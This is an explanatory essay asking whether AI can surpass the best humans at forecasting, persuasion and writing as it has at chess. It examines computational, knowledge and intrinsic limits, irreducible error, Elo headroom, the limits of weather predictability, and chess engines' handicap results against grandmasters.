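# Computational and intrinsic limits on performance: whether AI can surpass humans at writing and persuasion as it did at chess

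## What are the three kinds of limit on human performance?

One of the main disputes about artificial intelligence (AI) is how far machines can surpass people at intellectual work. Chess is the standard example of machines far surpassing people. Stockfish, a free chess program, would easily beat Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the greatest human player of all time. Persuasive writing seems different. A good essay in favour of a congestion charge will persuade some of its readers, and a better one will persuade a few more. It is hard to imagine an essay as far above the best human essay as Stockfish is above Carlsen, and harder to say how it would affect its readers.

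The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this difference comes from the tasks themselves and will persist as machines improve. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they reject the usual picture of a superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability. Part of their case is that most kinds of work leave little room to improve on what skilled people already do. In a 2025 World Bank slide deck, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists three limits to human abilities, with an example of each: computational limits (chess), intrinsic limits (writing) and knowledge limits (medical research). Below them he states his thesis that "most tasks aren't like chess." The slide does not define the three kinds of limit.

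### Computation, knowledge and the task itself

A *computational limit* on performance comes from how much the performer can calculate, search or remember in the time allowed. Chess is a good example. Both players know the rules and see the whole board, so enough calculation would find the best move, but people can't calculate that much. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* asks whether the chess engine Stockfish would beat Magnus Carlsen because computers are so good at chess or because people, even Carlsen, are bad at it. If the limit is computational, the second explanation is at least as apt as the first.

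Humans would probably still lose to the best chess programs if they had more time to think. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes a hypothetical match in which all the world's grandmasters agree on one move a day against AlphaZero, a program DeepMind revealed in 2017 that learned chess without any human games. The essay's author would bet a life's savings on AlphaZero winning a hundred games before the humans won one. Nobody has held such a match, so this is only a wager, but it illustrates that people are limited by memory and breadth of search as well as time.

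A *knowledge limit* comes from facts that nobody yet knows and that people can learn only by observation or experiment. For example, even a researcher with perfect memory and logic would have to give a new compound to patients and wait to find out whether it prevents strokes. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero needed three hours of training to become better at chess than any human, because it could generate all its experience by playing against itself. Waymo's cars have been in development for some twenty years, because the developers had to check each stage in painstaking field trials. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the same contrast and extend it to science. They argue that new knowledge about drugs or economic policy will often require experiments on people, and that societies probably will not, and should not, let such experiments multiply quickly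 for the sake of AI development.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, disputes how firm this limit is. A teenager can learn to drive within months without practising every day, and the quickest drive tolerably after less than twenty-four hours at the wheel. So the twenty years may reflect how little the machines learned from each mile more than how many miles the task requires. This is a good point about driving. It means that part of an apparent knowledge limit can be a computational limit, because the facts were available but the learner could not extract them. The argument applies much less to the compound, where the decisive observation does not exist until patients have taken it.

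An *intrinsic limit* comes from the task itself and remains however much the performer computes or knows. Chance is one source, since no amount of thought improves a guess about a fair coin. But tasks without chance can have intrinsic limits too. Any attentive adult can learn to play noughts and crosses without error, and two players who make no errors always draw, so no computer could do better than draw against that adult. The game's *headroom*, meaning the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance on a stated measure, is zero. Chess is also a game of full information and strict turns, but it has headroom, because machines play it much better than people do.

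### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument turns on *irreducible error*, the part of a predictor's error that no method could remove, given the information available. A little algebra makes the idea exact. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score: the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions, so that lower is better. Suppose that the available information supports a probability *q* for some event, and that a forecaster announces *p*. The score the forecaster should expect is

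*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, while *q*(1 − *q*) does not depend on the forecast. If the evidence supports 70 per cent and the forecaster says 60, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. Saying 70 would lower it only to 0.21. This is the situation Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, where the error is large but even the best forecaster could remove only a small part of it.

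The size of the irreducible part depends on what information counts as "available". If an election looks like an even bet, the irreducible part is 0.25. A good poll that will move the odds to 80 per cent for one side or the other lowers it to 0.16, though nothing about the voters has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their follow-up of September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they write that better polling leads to better forecasting and that irreducible error is not fixed for all time. In the April essay they had traced it to the "inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon", which suggests that no poll could reduce it. The later formulation is more usable, but it implies that some of what they call irreducible error is a knowledge limit.

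### The argument and its two predictions

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor take a broad view of human ability. They argue that biology doesn't fix it, because what people can do depends on their tools, including AI. They grant that people are slow, and they attribute machines' dominance at chess to speed. But they think there are few real-world tasks on which human limitations are "so telling" that AI can "blow past" people. In many other areas, they argue, irreducible error is high and people already perform close to the limit it sets. They say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this is true of forecasting because the computations are fairly straightforward, so trained teams with simple software can "squeeze (almost) all the juice there is to squeeze."

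A task can have high irreducible error while people still perform far below the limit. In blackjack, the cards fall at random and even a perfect player loses many hands, yet most people play much worse than they could. The claim that humans are near the limit therefore needs its own evidence. The AI Futures Project rejects that claim, while granting that some error is irreducible.

The essay derives two predictions from this view. The first is that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, where "trained humans" means particularly teams, and especially humans with simple automated tools. The second is the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest."

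The qualifications make both predictions harder to refute. The standard of comparison is a trained person or team, so a machine that beats the average member of the public would not be enough. "Meaningfully" is not quantified, so the predictions are consistent with a small but real machine lead. The prediction about persuasion covers only getting people to take actions that harm themselves. A chatbot that changed more opinions on tax policy than a skilled canvasser did, or that talked more patients into taking a medicine they needed, would not refute it, though either result would bear on the broader idea that human persuaders are near a limit. A 2026 critique, *ai is not normal technology*, holds that evidence is already falsifying both predictions.

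Letting the human team use tools complicates the comparison because, as Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide, advances in AI may improve both sides. If the team may consult the best AI forecaster, it can always copy the machine's answer and tie. *ai is not normal technology* similarly objects to the essay's claim that AI is not more intelligent than people who use AI, because once the unit is "human + AI", every gain by the machine counts as a gain for the human. The forecasting prediction avoids this problem by specifying "simple" tools. A team with a spreadsheet and a formula for averaging its members' estimates is a fair opponent that could lose to an AI.

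### Why writing?

The essay's two test cases are forecasting and persuasion. Narayanan uses writing as the example of an intrinsic limit on his slide but gives no argument for it there. The following explanation is therefore a reconstruction of his likely reasons, and he may have others.

One probable reason is that readers disagree about quality. The rules of chess decide who won, but one reader of a short story may admire the plainness that another finds flat, and a revision that pleases the first may disappoint the second. If much of the judgement is peculiar to each reader, no single text can score very high with all of them, whether a human or an AI wrote it. The other probable reason is that a text can change a reader only so much. People come to an essay with beliefs, interests and loyalties acquired over decades, spend ten minutes reading it, and then talk to friends who have not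 read it. The *persuasive effect* of a message, the average change in belief or behaviour that it causes compared with a control group, may have a low ceiling however skilled the author is.

Both reasons are plausible, but neither shows that the best human writers are near the limit. Disagreement among readers limits how well a single text can work for everybody, but it is less of an obstacle to a writer who can produce a different version for each reader, which a machine can do far more easily than a novelist. And even if there is a ceiling on what texts can do, human writers could be well below it, as in blackjack. Narayanan would need a further argument, perhaps that people have practised on one another for thousands of years and have found most of what works. That is a reasonable guess about persuasion and style.

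### One task, several limits

The slide pairs each limit with one task, but a single task can involve all three. For example, someone writing to a charity's past donors may have time to draft and compare only three versions of the letter, while a computer could compare thousands. This is a computational limit. She also faces a knowledge limit, because she doesn't know which donors have lost a parent to the disease the charity works on, and could find out only by asking. The third limit is intrinsic, because some donors have no money to spare this year and wouldn't be able to give however good the letter was.

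The examples on the slide also involve more than one kind of limit. Chess has an intrinsic limit too, because nobody can force a win from a drawn position against an opponent who makes no mistakes. This limit matters more as machines get closer to perfect play. In medicine, better computation can improve researchers' choice of which of many thousands of compounds to test, though it cannot replace the trial. Calling chess "computational" means that computation is the limit that holds people back most at present. A rough way to find the main limit is to imagine giving the performer unlimited time and memory, and to ask how much better the work would get. The next step is to imagine adding every fact that observation could supply. Any remaining shortfall from perfection is intrinsic.

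For AI, the amount of improvement at the first step matters most, because machines have plenty of calculation and memory. Even when a task has a severe knowledge limit, a machine can still have much to gain before it reaches that limit.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who argue about limits on AI tend to conflate three claims: that AI will not exceed the best humans at a task, that it will not exceed them by much, and that exceeding them will not matter.

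The claim that AI will not exceed humans at all is the least interesting of the three, and a single well-run contest can refute it. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an essay of August 2026, treats it as uncontroversial that the best possible forecasting is above current levels, if only by a fraction of a percent, since even the best human forecaster sometimes has a bad day. Narayanan and Kapoor do not need to deny this, because "blow past" and "meaningfully outperform" describe the size of a lead. The AI Futures Project blurs the distinction between any lead and a large one when it describes them as suggesting that superintelligence may be impossible, "or at least top out at a level around the best humans".

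It is harder to say whether the lead will be large, because that requires a measure and an estimate of how far above the best humans it is possible to score. *Dramatically superhuman* should mean ahead of the best humans by a large margin on a meaningful measure, not just winning more often than not. A program that won 55 out of 100 games against the world champion would be better than the champion but not dramatically superhuman, so its victory would be little evidence of whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

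The claim that a lead will not matter is about consequences, and it can be true or false whatever the size of the lead. AlphaZero is far better than humans at chess, but this gives it no power over anything except chess games; *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses the example to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence. A small lead can still earn a great deal of money for a trader who forecasts slightly better than the market on thousands of contracts. Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate reason to expect AI's effects to arrive slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they argue that benefits and risks come with deployment, and that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside those systems, where better technical design cannot remove them. That argument could still hold if both of their predictions failed. And even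 if there is very little room to improve on human performance at forecasting and persuasion, a machine that achieved all of that improvement would not necessarily be harmless.

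## How can we tell how much room is left above the best humans?

A single match can show that a machine plays better than a person. It takes more to show how much better, or how much better anything could be. Chess players measure strength with the *Elo rating*, a number for each player. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score between the players, where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For a player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, the expected score is

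1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated player's expected score to 0.64, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. After every game, the ratings change according to how far the result differed from the expected score, so a player who beats a much stronger opponent gains a lot. *Measuring skill and chance in games* (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2020) rates players of chess, poker, tennis and other games this way, and starts everyone at zero because only the differences between ratings affect the predictions.

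A rating gap can't show how close anyone is to perfect play, because ratings only compare players with each other. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. Two adults who play noughts and crosses without error have a rating gap of zero, and so do two six-year-olds who play it equally badly. To measure how far either pair is from perfection, they would have to play a perfect player.

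Elo ratings can also exaggerate a small difference in ability, because a rating gap measures how reliably one competitor beats another, not by how much. Suppose one sprinter is always a hundredth of a second faster than another, and chance never affects the result. She wins every race, and the Elo formula can only represent a certain win as an infinite rating gap.

### How chance hides skill

Random disturbances have the opposite effect. Suppose that a coin flip decides 80 per cent of a game's contests and the better player wins the rest. A perfect player wins the 20 per cent that depend on skill and half of the others, for a total of 60 per cent. That corresponds to an Elo lead of about 70 points, which no further improvement could increase. Even if the part of the game that depends on skill were as deep as chess, a perfect player's results would appear only slightly better than the opposition's.

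Duersch and colleagues measure how much chance there is in real games by replacing a random share of chess results with coin flips and seeing how closely the ratings bunch together. Poker ratings bunch about as closely as chess ratings do when coin flips replace 75 per cent of the results. The researchers also compare poker with an idealised game in which the better player always wins. To match poker, coin flips have to replace 85 per cent of that game's results, and the better player then wins 57.5 per cent of the time.

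Skill at poker still matters over many games, because luck averages out. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* reports that after about a hundred games, a player one standard deviation better than the opponent will probably have won more of them. In the coin example, someone who wins 60 per cent of single contests has about a 97 per cent chance of being ahead after a hundred. The headroom therefore depends on whether we measure one contest or a long series. A presidential candidate has one election to win, while a company that sends a million sales letters a month can expect even a slight advantage to increase its income noticeably.

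How closely ratings bunch together is also an unreliable guide to how much room is left, because it depends on who is playing. Adults who play noughts and crosses all have about the same rating, although the game involves no chance. When the best performers in a field are hardly better than the rest, luck may outweigh skill, everyone may have reached the ceiling, or everyone may be stuck at about the same distance below it. Duersch and colleagues designed their method for courts that have to separate games of skill from gambling, and for that purpose it doesn't matter which explanation is right.

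### What "superhuman" means

These problems of measurement make the word "superhuman" hard to define. A program that reads chest X-rays better than three out of four radiologists would be better than 99 per cent of people, since few people can read an X-ray at all. But most patients would not call it superhuman if they could see the fourth radiologist instead. It is less clear what to call the program if only one radiologist in the world can still beat it, or if that radiologist has retired. This question doesn't arise in chess, because the best programs beat everyone.

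Cost matters too. Two programs may both read X-rays slightly better than any radiologist, but doing it for a penny per X-ray is a different achievement from using a data centre for a week on each one.

Measuring persuasion involves even more choices. A program might be better than any human at shifting opinions that people hold weakly, but worse at shifting the ones they care about. It might get more people to give five dollars to a charity, but fewer to volunteer every weekend. The result could also depend on whether the program has read a person's old posts and whether that person knows they are talking to a machine. There may be no single answer to whether the program is a superhuman persuader.

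Even on a single task, the choice of measure can make the same lead look large or small. The best chemist in a department may run experiments only a little more carefully than a typical colleague. But if we count discoveries that changed the field, the typical colleague has none, so the best chemist's lead is infinite as a ratio. Anyone who calls a machine dramatically superhuman therefore has to name the measure, such as the number of extra voters it persuades in every thousand.

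### Finding the floor

Headroom is easiest to measure when we know the best possible performance. Computer scientists have solved draughts, for example, and shown that two perfect players always draw. They can therefore go through a champion's games and find each move that threw away a draw or a win. Very few tasks outside games have a known optimum.

For predictions, the equivalent of perfect play is having only irreducible error. In the earlier example, where the evidence supported 70 per cent and the forecaster said 60, irreducible error accounted for 0.21 of the expected Brier score of 0.22.

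In practice the forecaster sees only the average score, and very different forecasts can produce 0.22. Someone who says 54 per cent when the evidence supports 90 per cent also scores about 0.22 on average, but the best possible score in that case is 0.09. The first forecaster could remove about a twentieth of the error, and the second more than half. We can tell them apart only if we know the probability that the evidence supports.

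When many cases are identical, we can sometimes calculate the lowest error any forecaster could achieve and compare the best humans with it. Suppose a hospital has a thousand patients with identical records, and 700 of them recover. Nobody can tell from the records alone which patients will recover, so no doctor or machine using only those records can get an average squared error (Brier score) below 0.21. Elections and wars don't repeat identically, so nobody can calculate the lowest possible error for them this way.

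The floor also depends on the task. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) divides expected squared error into irreducible error, which is the floor, and "learning error", for human experts as well as statistical models. The method of prediction affects only the learning error, while the definition of the task affects both. For example, if the machine receives the nurses' notes and the doctor doesn't, they are doing different tasks with different floors, and the machine may win without being any better at using evidence. If both have the notes but only the machine has time to read them, its lead is real and comes from a computational limit on the doctor.

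*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) argues that researchers are too quick to call error irreducible. A prediction can fail because the model has the wrong form, because outcomes were recorded badly, or because inputs are missing or inaccurate. Better research could in principle remove all of these errors, and only the remainder is truly random. Predictability also depends on the exact question. It is easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when, and easier to predict a person's vote at the next election than their vote two elections later. The paper concludes that we can't know whether a field has reached its ceiling, because we don't know what data people will be able to collect in future.

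That is too strong for coins and draughts, but it seems right about social life. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore can't show that forecasters are near the lowest possible error, and their critics can't show that anyone could remove the error that remains. A better score proves that the lowest possible error was below the previous best, but a failure to improve proves much less, because the next method or source of data might succeed.

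### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Theory can sometimes identify a limit on performance before anyone reaches it. The best-studied example is weather forecasting, where meteorologists have long held that forecasts for particular days cannot be useful more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

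If errors double every five days, each halving of the error in the initial measurements adds five days to the forecast, so doubling alone sets no limit as long as instruments keep improving. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a worse possibility, the butterfly effect in its strict sense, in which the smallest errors grow fastest and forecasts have a limit that better instruments can't remove. A gust that no instrument recorded alters a cloud, the cloud alters a storm, and within days the storm alters the weather across a continent. To use invented numbers, the first halving of the initial error might add five days, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. If that pattern continued, the total gain would never reach ten days, however good the instruments became.

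Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated the limit of weather forecasting in 2019 with two modern global models. They found that a nearly perfect model, starting with a tenth of the current uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, would extend forecasts by at most five days. Penn State, Zhang's university, reported that reliable forecasts for the middle latitudes then reached nine or ten days and that the limit was about two weeks. Žagar and Szunyogh disputed the method, and Zhang's team answered them in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020). Vonich and Hakim cite other simulations that put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

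By Zhang's figures, forecasters who already have satellites and supercomputers could extend their range by about half. Someone with only a barometer and a view of the sky would have much more room to improve.

Vonich and Hakim think the limit may be much further away. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to adjust the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this hundreds of times. The adjusted forecasts had 86 per cent less error at ten days, and even the smallest reduction was 77 per cent. In 61 of the forecasts, which they optimised over a longer period, practical skill lasted 27.5 days and some detectable skill lasted 33.

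Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing what the weather did. The result is meant to show that some starting states produce forecasts that stay accurate for about a month. But the adjustments might be compensating for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting the measurements. To check this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model with a different design. Its error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could take in only about half of the adjusted information, which explains part of the difference. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments partly correct the measurements and partly compensate for GraphCast's faults. On average the adjustments strengthen the circulation of air over the tropics, which other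 evidence suggests the records understate, and this is one reason to think some of the corrections are real.

Another reason for caution is that AI weather models do not reproduce the strict butterfly effect at all, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They trained models to work out past weather from present weather. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy the traces of earlier states, and small errors grow rapidly when a simulation runs backwards. Yet one model stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward counterpart.

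Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that AI weather models miss the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the complete data showed something very similar to it, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed the same pattern. The version that moves forward a day at a time was skilful for 9.3 days. The version that moves forward an hour at a time was skilful for only 2.0 days, but its error growth was much closer to what the butterfly effect predicts.

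It is hard to disprove a limit with a model that lacks the mechanism behind it. Vonich and Hakim know that GraphCast doesn't show the rapid early growth of small errors, but they suggest that such errors may affect large weather patterns less than the theory says, because their forecasts followed the real atmosphere for a month. However, they chose the starting states after seeing the outcomes, which weakens this evidence. I would therefore keep two weeks as the best estimate of the limit for forecasts made from observations available in time, though the limit for large patterns could be about twice as long.

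Weather research also shows that a theoretical limit may apply to only one method. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, an earlier estimate held that forecasting from past data alone would require 10^30 years of records. Today's models do it with about forty. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day that closely resembled today, a method that people have since replaced. Neural networks don't work that way. A limit derived from how errors grow in the atmosphere, by contrast, applies to every method. Nobody has a theory as good as either of these for elections or essays.

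### Is the ceiling at the human level?

A limit can be real and still be far above what most people achieve, as in blackjack. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued that uncertainty accumulates as we look further ahead, until extra computing power no longer helps, and that this limits useful intelligence. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes him and answers that limits to prediction don't imply that humans are close to them.

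The AI Futures Project makes the same objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, citing the history of human records. The best performer in a village of 100 people will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. Better tools then raise the record again. In forecasting, an observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the upper limit. An observer in 2010 would have chosen individual *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in scored tournaments, and one in 2020 would have chosen teams of them. All three would have been wrong, so the AI Futures Project sees no reason to trust the current candidate, teams with simple software. It compares treating that candidate as the limit to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. *ai is not normal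 technology* likewise offers the history of chess as a sign of how well Narayanan and Kapoor's argument may hold up.

This history shows that there was room above each earlier record, so today's best may not be the best possible either. But it doesn't show how much room is left. Suppose a hundred people attempt a task one after another, and their abilities come from the same distribution. The chance that the hundredth person sets a new record is one in a hundred, because each of the hundred is equally likely to be the best. This is true for any continuous distribution, including one with a hard ceiling.

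For example, suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the maximum possible score. The best of ten people will score 0.909 on average, the best of a hundred 0.990, and the best of a thousand 0.999. If we keep testing more people, someone will eventually beat the record, but the average room left above the best score shrinks from about 0.09 with ten people to 0.001 with a thousand.

We can judge how much room is left partly by the size of successive improvements. If each new record beats the old one by as much as the last did, the ceiling is probably not close. Shrinking improvements suggest that it is, although a new tool can start another run of large gains, as engines did for human travel. The AI Futures Project lists the advances in forecasting without saying how much accuracy each one added, so its list doesn't show whether the gains are shrinking. The Project does concede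 that the remaining room in forecasting "may not be very much" and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose this example well.

The range of human ability is also weak evidence of how much room is left above the best humans. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* discusses the researcher Katja Grace's finding that chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best, which suggests that the human range is wide, at least in chess. But Grace points out that harmful mutations enter the population in every generation. These would make people differ in ability even if the best brains were hard to improve.

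A narrow range of human performance can mislead as well. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein on a fifteen-year study in which highly educated experts made long-term political forecasts no better than those of newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein inferred that the task was impossible. They may be right about the long term. But in later tournaments on events within the next year or so, some people were much better forecasters than others, including professional intelligence analysts. It would have been a mistake to infer from the experts' poor record that these shorter-term forecasts were impossible too.

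The AI Futures Project also argues from evolution. Our ancestors gained nothing from getting the lowest possible Brier score, so it would be strange if evolution had made us able to get it. This is convincing for forecasting and even more so for chess. I find it less convincing for persuasion, because people who could win allies and settle quarrels in their favour probably had more surviving children. Evolution would also have favoured listeners who were hard to fool, which could lower the ceiling for every persuader, human or machine. This doesn't show that the best human persuaders are at the ceiling, but it makes that more plausible than it is for chess players.

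All these arguments rest on the idea that if the ceiling could be anywhere, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to lie just above the best humans. I think this is a reasonable starting point, but it would be no coincidence if people improved with practice until they reached the ceiling, as they do in noughts and crosses. Kahneman and Klein say that experts develop reliable intuitions when a task has stable cues and gives them long practice with quick, clear feedback. Political forecasters and essayists rarely get such feedback, which is some reason to think they have not learned everything they could from their evidence.

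Yet good feedback doesn't guarantee that people get close to the best possible performance. In a 1992 survey of research on expertise, James Shanteau listed chess masters among the professions that perform well, along with accountants and weather forecasters. Chess masters play by fixed rules, learn the result of every game within hours and can study centuries of earlier games, but machines still beat all of them.

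## Why do machines beat humans by so much at chess?

To see why machines had so much room to improve on human chess, it helps to know how an engine chooses a move.

An engine first lists the legal moves, typically about thirty. For each of them it lists the opponent's legal replies, then its own answers to those replies, and so on. The number of sequences soon becomes enormous: with thirty choices every time, two moves by each side already produce 810,000. So the engine stops at some depth and gives each position it has reached a score, the *evaluation*. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side will choose the move that is best for it. If *V* is the value of a position to the player whose turn it is, then

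*V*(position) = the largest value of −*V*(position after the move) among the legal moves

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is equally bad for the player.

The engine can ignore most of the sequences. Suppose it has found that one move leaves it half a pawn ahead against the best replies. It then examines a second move and finds a reply that wins its bishop for nothing. It can drop the second move at once, because the opponent will choose that reply or a stronger one. In the best case, this shortcut reduces the 810,000 sequences to 1,799 without changing the result. Engines also skip moves that merely look unpromising, which saves more time but occasionally causes them to miss a strong move. They use the saved time to look further ahead. Their preferred move can change as they do so (Regan 2026, *Chess Research and Public Interests*).

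Programmers used to write the evaluation by hand, with a set number of points for a knight and a small bonus for a safe king. According to its release notes, Stockfish dropped the last of its handwritten evaluation in version 16.1, and a neural network now does all the scoring. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero, has a larger network that is also used to choose which moves to examine, so it searches far fewer positions than Stockfish does.

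### Practice without limit

AlphaZero and Leela learned by self-play. The network starts with random settings and no chess knowledge beyond the rules. It plays against itself, and the result of each game labels the positions in it. If White won, they become examples of good positions for White. Training adjusts the network to predict the results and the moves that the search ranked highest. The improved network then plays better games, which provide better examples.

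A single game's result is weak evidence about any one position in it, because the winner may have been losing at move 20. But such errors average out over enough games. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports that by June 2024 Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games, or about a million a day. Someone who played ten games every day for sixty years would play 219,000. Stockfish benefits from Leela's practice too. According to the release notes for Stockfish 19, its developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network.

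Few tasks suit computer practice as well as chess. The rules are exact, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Both players see the whole board, so the learner isn't held back by missing facts about the world. Practice takes only computing time, and a lost game harms nobody. The rules also determine who won, so nobody has to judge the quality of a game.

Chess games are also long enough for small advantages to add up. Suppose that the better player gains a little on each move on average, but that the gain varies from move to move by about 3.3 times that average. The better player is then ahead 62 per cent of the time after one move, 97 per cent after 40 moves and 99.6 per cent after 80. Real chess is less tidy, but the model shows how a slight advantage on each move can become near-certain victory. Games between top engines last about that long, averaging 82 moves in My TCEC Experience's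 *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025).

### How large is the lead?

In the world federation's March 2026 list, Magnus Carlsen was rated 2840 and Hikaru Nakamura was second at 2810 (*Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List*, 2026). Engine ratings are much higher, but they come from separate pools in which engines play only each other. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, both for games that start with the back-row pieces rearranged. With these ratings, the Elo formula predicts that Carlsen would score one point in about 300 games against Stockfish by the first list and one in about 1,360 by the second. Neither prediction is reliable, because the engine ratings aren't calibrated against human ratings.

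The lead took time to develop. IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) notes that this doesn't prove it was the stronger player overall. The paper dates machines overtaking the best humans to 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list and Kasparov, the top-rated human, had 2851. By July 2020 the best engine on the Swedish list was rated 3558. The highest rating any human has achieved is Carlsen's 2882, in 2014.

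### Games in which the engine gives up a piece

Handicap matches avoid the problem of separate rating pools, because the engine plays humans directly. The engine starts with a piece missing, and the handicap that makes the match even measures its lead. The writer Scott Alexander says in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that a one-pawn handicap was once enough for the best humans to win again, and that engines can now give them about 2.4 pawns.

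The best evidence comes from special versions of Leela. In March 2024 Leela started without a knight against the grandmaster David Navara and lost 7–3, according to VnExpress. Its developers then trained a network on games that began with a knight missing, against an engine that imitated strong human play. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the new network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, who had fifteen minutes a game plus ten seconds a move. Another engine, Komodo Dragon, had the best earlier record against grandmasters at these odds, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses.

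Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the handicap versions of Leela on his home computers, has recorded many of the later results. They appear in Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Opponent | Leela gives up | Human's time for the game | Leela's score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
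| Awonder Liang, grandmaster | knight | rapid and blitz | 9.5–4.5 | VnExpress |
| Joel Benjamin, grandmaster, January 2025 | knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 | VnExpress |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | knight | blitz | 14–2 | Kaufman |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | rook | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 | Leela Chess Zero |
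| 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166, November 2025 | rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22–9 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster, March 2026 | queen, for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |

Kaufman converts these handicaps into pawns by counting the loss of the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1, which puts a knight at about 3, a rook at about 4 and a queen at about 8. Alexander's figure of 2.4 pawns is therefore much too low for blitz, where Leela can give most of the world's best players a rook and still win. Xiong was the only player to beat it in the queen-for-knight challenge, and several other grandmasters didn't come close. That handicap is worth roughly five pawns, if we can simply subtract the values.

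In slow games, however, with ninety minutes for each player, Kaufman estimates that someone rated about 2600 would break even if Leela started without a knight, and someone rated about 2400 if it started without a rook. That makes one pawn worth about 200 rating points. By extrapolation, a handicap of 2.4 pawns would give an even match with someone rated 2720, and Carlsen would need only 1.8. So for slow chess Alexander's figure is about right for a strong grandmaster and perhaps a little high for the very best. The evidence is thin, though. Only two people played Leela with a knight handicap in Jerusalem, and Benjamin won his match although he was rated only 2473. But Leela could have been stronger, since it was playing at blitz speed, with up to twelve games at once on one graphics card.

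Whether an engine can win after giving up a queen depends on the opponent and the time control, though Alexander also mentions, without endorsing it, an AI model's opinion that no engine ever could. According to Kaufman, Nakamura only drew a match against an engine at queen odds in bullet chess, which is faster than blitz, and people need to be close to international master strength to break even at those odds in blitz. There is no comparable result against a top player in slow chess.

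### How far away is perfect play?

A player who starts a rook ahead should win against anyone. In Jerusalem the humans won only 5 of their 31 games with an extra rook, so in the other 26 their mistakes turned a win into a draw or a loss. The mistakes weren't always glaring. Kaufman checked the games with the accuracy measure of the chess website Lichess, which uses Stockfish, and found that nobody won with less than 97 per cent accuracy, while some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

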